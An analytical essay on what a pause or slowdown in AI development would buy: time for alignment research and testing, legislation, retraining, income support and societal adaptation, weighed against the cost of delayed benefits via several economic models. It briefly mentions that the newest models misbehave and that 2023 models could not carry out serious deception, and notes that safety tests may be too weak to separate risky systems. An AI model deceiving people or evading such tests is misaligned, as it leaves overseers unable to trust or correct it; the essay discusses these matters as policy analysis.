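Amodei writes that whenever someone proposed slowing AI, the question was what they would do with the extra time. He thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Using them to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

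By September 2026 he did have a use in mind for extra time. The newest models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger. He also wants time for the public to decide how society should use the technology.

He considers only alignment research when he dismisses the 2023 pause, but legislators and employment offices did not need better models to begin their work. The waiting period he proposed in November would gain much less than a year, about two months on Lifland's estimate for automated AI research. The value of each use therefore depends on how much anyone could do in a few months, as well as in a year or two.

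### Alignment research and testing

Amodei's year or two is a judgement. Lifland thinks the work will take much longer, even if AI systems do much of it.

Time may also be worth more at some stages than at others. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects only moderate progress on safety while researchers have to study weaker models. Once a system with fully general abilities exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. He assumes that progress would then be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, before returns diminish.

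Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, reaches a similar conclusion for a world without a global agreement. He argues that companies that care about alignment should save their lead over less careful rivals until the last possible moment, when they can use it to do research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He admits that this is dangerous, because the companies would have to recognise the moment and then stop just when continuing would be most profitable.

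Testing a finished model takes less time than making it safe. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, and waiting 60 to 90 days would allow much more thorough testing. But testers can only find problems, and the developer may need to retrain the model to fix them.

### Making laws

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow legislation can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, were to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards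 meant to guide companies were not ready.

On that timetable, most of the high-risk rules would apply six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them. An extra year would have covered less than a sixth of that time. The technology also changed, with ChatGPT coming out 19 months after the proposal. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them.

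American legislation is no quicker. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that even the recent moves towards regulation are at least a year behind the technology. He defends the earlier lack of binding rules, arguing that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the most important risks. Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety tests, and now wants compulsory testing modelled on aircraft regulation. *Radical Optionality* suggests that governments can build their capacity to regulate in the years before legislators know what laws to write.

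Officials can act within days if they use powers they already have, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5, though its order also cut off defenders. A few extra months would probably help most where a bill is already drafted and an agency has the staff to enforce it.

### Retraining, income support and public debate

Retraining also takes years to show results. The economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people and found that the average effect on employment was close to zero at first but became more positive two to three years after the programme ended, especially for training. A worker who starts a one-year course may therefore benefit only after three or four years, and only if the new occupation still needs people by then.

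Governments can send people money much faster. In March 2020 Congress approved payments to most American households, and tens of millions of people had theirs within three weeks. Amodei suggests wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, along with training grants and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He would add long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Governments can design such schemes before the job losses begin, without slowing AI.

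Public deliberation can take only months if the question is narrow. An Irish citizens' assembly of 99 members began discussing abortion in November 2016 and finished in April 2017, and a referendum followed in May 2018. Britain took eight years to legislate on research on human embryos. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and Parliament passed a law in 1990. How society should use AI is a much broader question, so a citizens' assembly could more easily consider one part of it, such as whether companies may let AI design its own successors.

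### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Some preparations work even after a dangerous capability has spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find them by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Containment acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three by helping society avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its effects.

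In one example, a criminal uses AI for spear phishing, sending deceptive emails tailored to particular employees. The criminal wants to steal secret documents from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign government. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend itself with staff training and software that flags suspicious messages. If the criminal steals the files anyway, false documents among them make the real ones less useful. Governments can also discourage people with the relevant tacit knowledge from working for the buyer.

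Some invented numbers show how these measures combine:

| | What it changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Employees the criminal can reach | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Defend | Share who give away a password | 1% | 0.5% |
| Remedy | Average loss per stolen password | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Result | Expected loss | $1,000,000 | $125,000 |

Each measure only halves its own number, but together they remove seven-eighths of the loss.

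This calculation is misleading if one password is enough to open all the secret files. With 1,000 employees and an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of them gives away a password is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. More training would hardly help. The company should instead ensure that no single password is enough. Bernardi and colleagues suggest restricting the files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.

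A company can make such a change in weeks or months, but a whole society usually needs much longer. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. They blame such delays on poor shared understanding, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination. A pause in AI development gives people more time to fix these problems but doesn't fix them by itself.

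### Waiting to learn about the damage

Waiting can be useful even if nobody prepares, because experience may show whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) build an economic model on this idea in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

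In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Each quiet year is therefore mildly good news. After t such years, the chance that a disaster is still to come is

μ = 0.2e^(−t/20) ÷ (0.2e^(−t/20) + 0.8),

or 13 per cent after 10 years, 8 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × L.

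Here λ (0.05) is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, and η (0.5) is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. L is the total loss, in today's value, from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster.

Suppose the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, from the same starting point. After 20 years the new one produces 12.7 per cent more. If the damage in a sector would cancel the new technology's output, L is 50 times the old technology's yearly output. The right-hand side is 10.5 per cent, which is less than the 12.7 per cent gain, so the sector should switch. If the damage would be three times the new technology's output, L is about 211 times the old technology's yearly output and the right-hand side is 44 per cent, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. For the whole economy, the best path takes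 about 40 years to reach full adoption.

Their most surprising result is that a technology which improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when people misuse it. (When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster improvement favours faster adoption.)

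The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which the model reduces the value of future gains and losses. Acemoglu and Lensman set it at 4 per cent a year. They calculate total future damage by dividing the initial damage by the gap between the discount rate and the technology's rate of improvement. Raising the rate of improvement from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent shrinks the gap from 1.4 points to 0.2, which makes the same initial damage count seven times as much. If the technology improved at 4 per cent, the total would be infinite and the model would not produce an answer. Many people who want to slow AI expect it to improve much faster than that.

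Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly from wide use, as Collingridge thought, waiting teaches them much less. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors first might be better. Abstaining also doesn't protect a sector from other people's AI. For example, criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that has never bought an AI system.

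The model is more convincing about which sectors should delay adoption than about how long they should wait. Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and a single tax on all of them does not change which sectors go first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved reasonably safe, and they cite the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act as a similar approach. The alternative is to let companies adopt the technology and make them pay for any harm. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that such liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But a company could not pay in full for a catastrophe if the damages exceeded its assets.

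### Automation that outruns workers' savings

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, ask whether automation can be too fast even without the risk of disaster, because workers run out of money. In their model, machines can take over one of two occupations, which lowers wages there. Workers in that occupation occasionally get a chance to move to the other one, but they may first spend time unemployed or in training, and some of their skills are useless in the new job. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but they can borrow only a little.

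When companies decide how fast to automate, they ignore how much more money now can matter to displaced workers who can't borrow. Suppose that slower automation would pay a displaced worker $1,000 more this year and $1,100 less next year. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, the later $1,100 is worth $1,058 today, so a company would count the delay as a $58 loss. But a worker who is behind on the rent and can't get a loan might gladly give up $1,300 next year for $1,000 now, so giving up only $1,100 would be a good bargain.

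Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed version of their model to American data, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. The best policy in that version is a tax on automation that starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, rather than 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80 per cent rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent, but overall there is a gain of 0.20 per cent.

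A government would not need to slow automation if it could give displaced workers enough money. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching these workers' gain from the tax would take about $20,000 for the average automated worker, which would cost far more than the United States spends on its existing programme for workers displaced by trade. This budget argument weakens if AI makes the economy grow quickly enough to pay for the transfers.

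The model also assumes that people have another occupation to move into. The handloom weavers had few alternatives, and their children kept joining the trade. If AI could do nearly all office work within a few years, slowing it would spread out the loss of income but would not create other jobs for those workers. A delay may also be too short to help. A tax that postpones the halfway point by six years gives many workers time to change jobs, while a two-month wait gives them almost none.

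### Slow adoption as a natural brake

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that policy needs to add much delay, because new technologies spread slowly anyway. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. It separates invention, innovation and diffusion, and an article in Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, illustrates these stages. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan think most of the recent progress in generative AI has been invention. In slides on the essay, which share its title, Narayanan stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product.

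Even Amodei expects adoption to take years. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he predicted AI would be as capable as any human within two years but would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five.

Radiology, a common example, shows that workers can have time to adjust even where AI is adopted quickly, provided that the machines do only part of the job. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It also has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

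*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a change can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. For the question of extra time, a more practical objection is that adoption is slow where organisations have to buy software, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal who downloads a model needs none of those steps. AI companies also adopt their own models for research at once. Slow adoption therefore gives strong protection to jobs such as radiology but weak protection against cyberattacks and automated AI research, which are the dangers behind Amodei's proposal.

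### The cost of delay

Slower AI also means later benefits. Amodei says his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. Bostrom bases his whole analysis on such deaths. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes. He considers only the interests of people alive now and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation gives people 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, it cures ageing and gives them 1,400. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

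(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

The more useful version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and a year of research cuts it by a tenth, to 18 per cent. Waiting that year saves two percentage points of risk. It also exposes people to a one-in-40 chance of dying first, and so losing the 80 per cent chance of a much longer life, which costs another two points. The two sides nearly balance, so the best delay is short. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, a year saves five points and costs only about 1.3, so people should wait for years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

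| Yearly cut in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People who disagree about the risk can therefore accept the whole model and still reach opposite conclusions about a pause. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also discount future years by 3 per cent annually, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

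Leaving out future generations matters even more. In the case where the best delay is 9.4 years, the risk at launch is still about 19 per cent, which few people would accept if they also cared about everyone who might live later. Bostrom acknowledges that he sets future generations aside, and notes his earlier finding that counting them can justify very long delays if those delays make extinction less likely.

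Another assumption in the model is that death rates drop as soon as superintelligence arrives. A 90-day delay would lead to about 15 million more deaths only if AI would otherwise have prevented every death in those 90 days. Amodei says new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulatory trials and approval, and he wants regulators to prepare faster methods. Saving even one year through such reforms could bring treatments forward by more than a short pause in AI would delay them.

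Bostrom acknowledges that the best date differs from person to person. Old, sick or poor people have less to lose and should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal. But Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries about being killed in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. He calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Time that nobody uses

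A delay is also wasted if people wait for it to end before they act. EU legislators gave companies and standards bodies two years to prepare for the high-risk rules, and in the second year the Commission asked for more time. Amodei recalls that it was hard to persuade policymakers to do much about AI while it still looked like an ordinary consumer product, and he thinks Mythos made many of them more willing to act. A slowdown that prevented such alarming events might reduce the pressure to prepare.

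There are exceptions. Bernardi and colleagues report that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws spread widely. The biologists at Asilomar gave laboratories a reason to prepare by allowing riskier experiments only once safer bacteria existed.

Instead of a fixed delay, Bostrom suggests that developers keep working on a system while it fails its safety tests, and launch it sooner if it keeps passing. But the tests may be too weak. In his model, a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes nine tests in ten, and one with a 20 per cent chance passes eight in ten. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly a hundred independent tests, and a company with an expensive model waiting for release would be tempted to stop after the first few passes.
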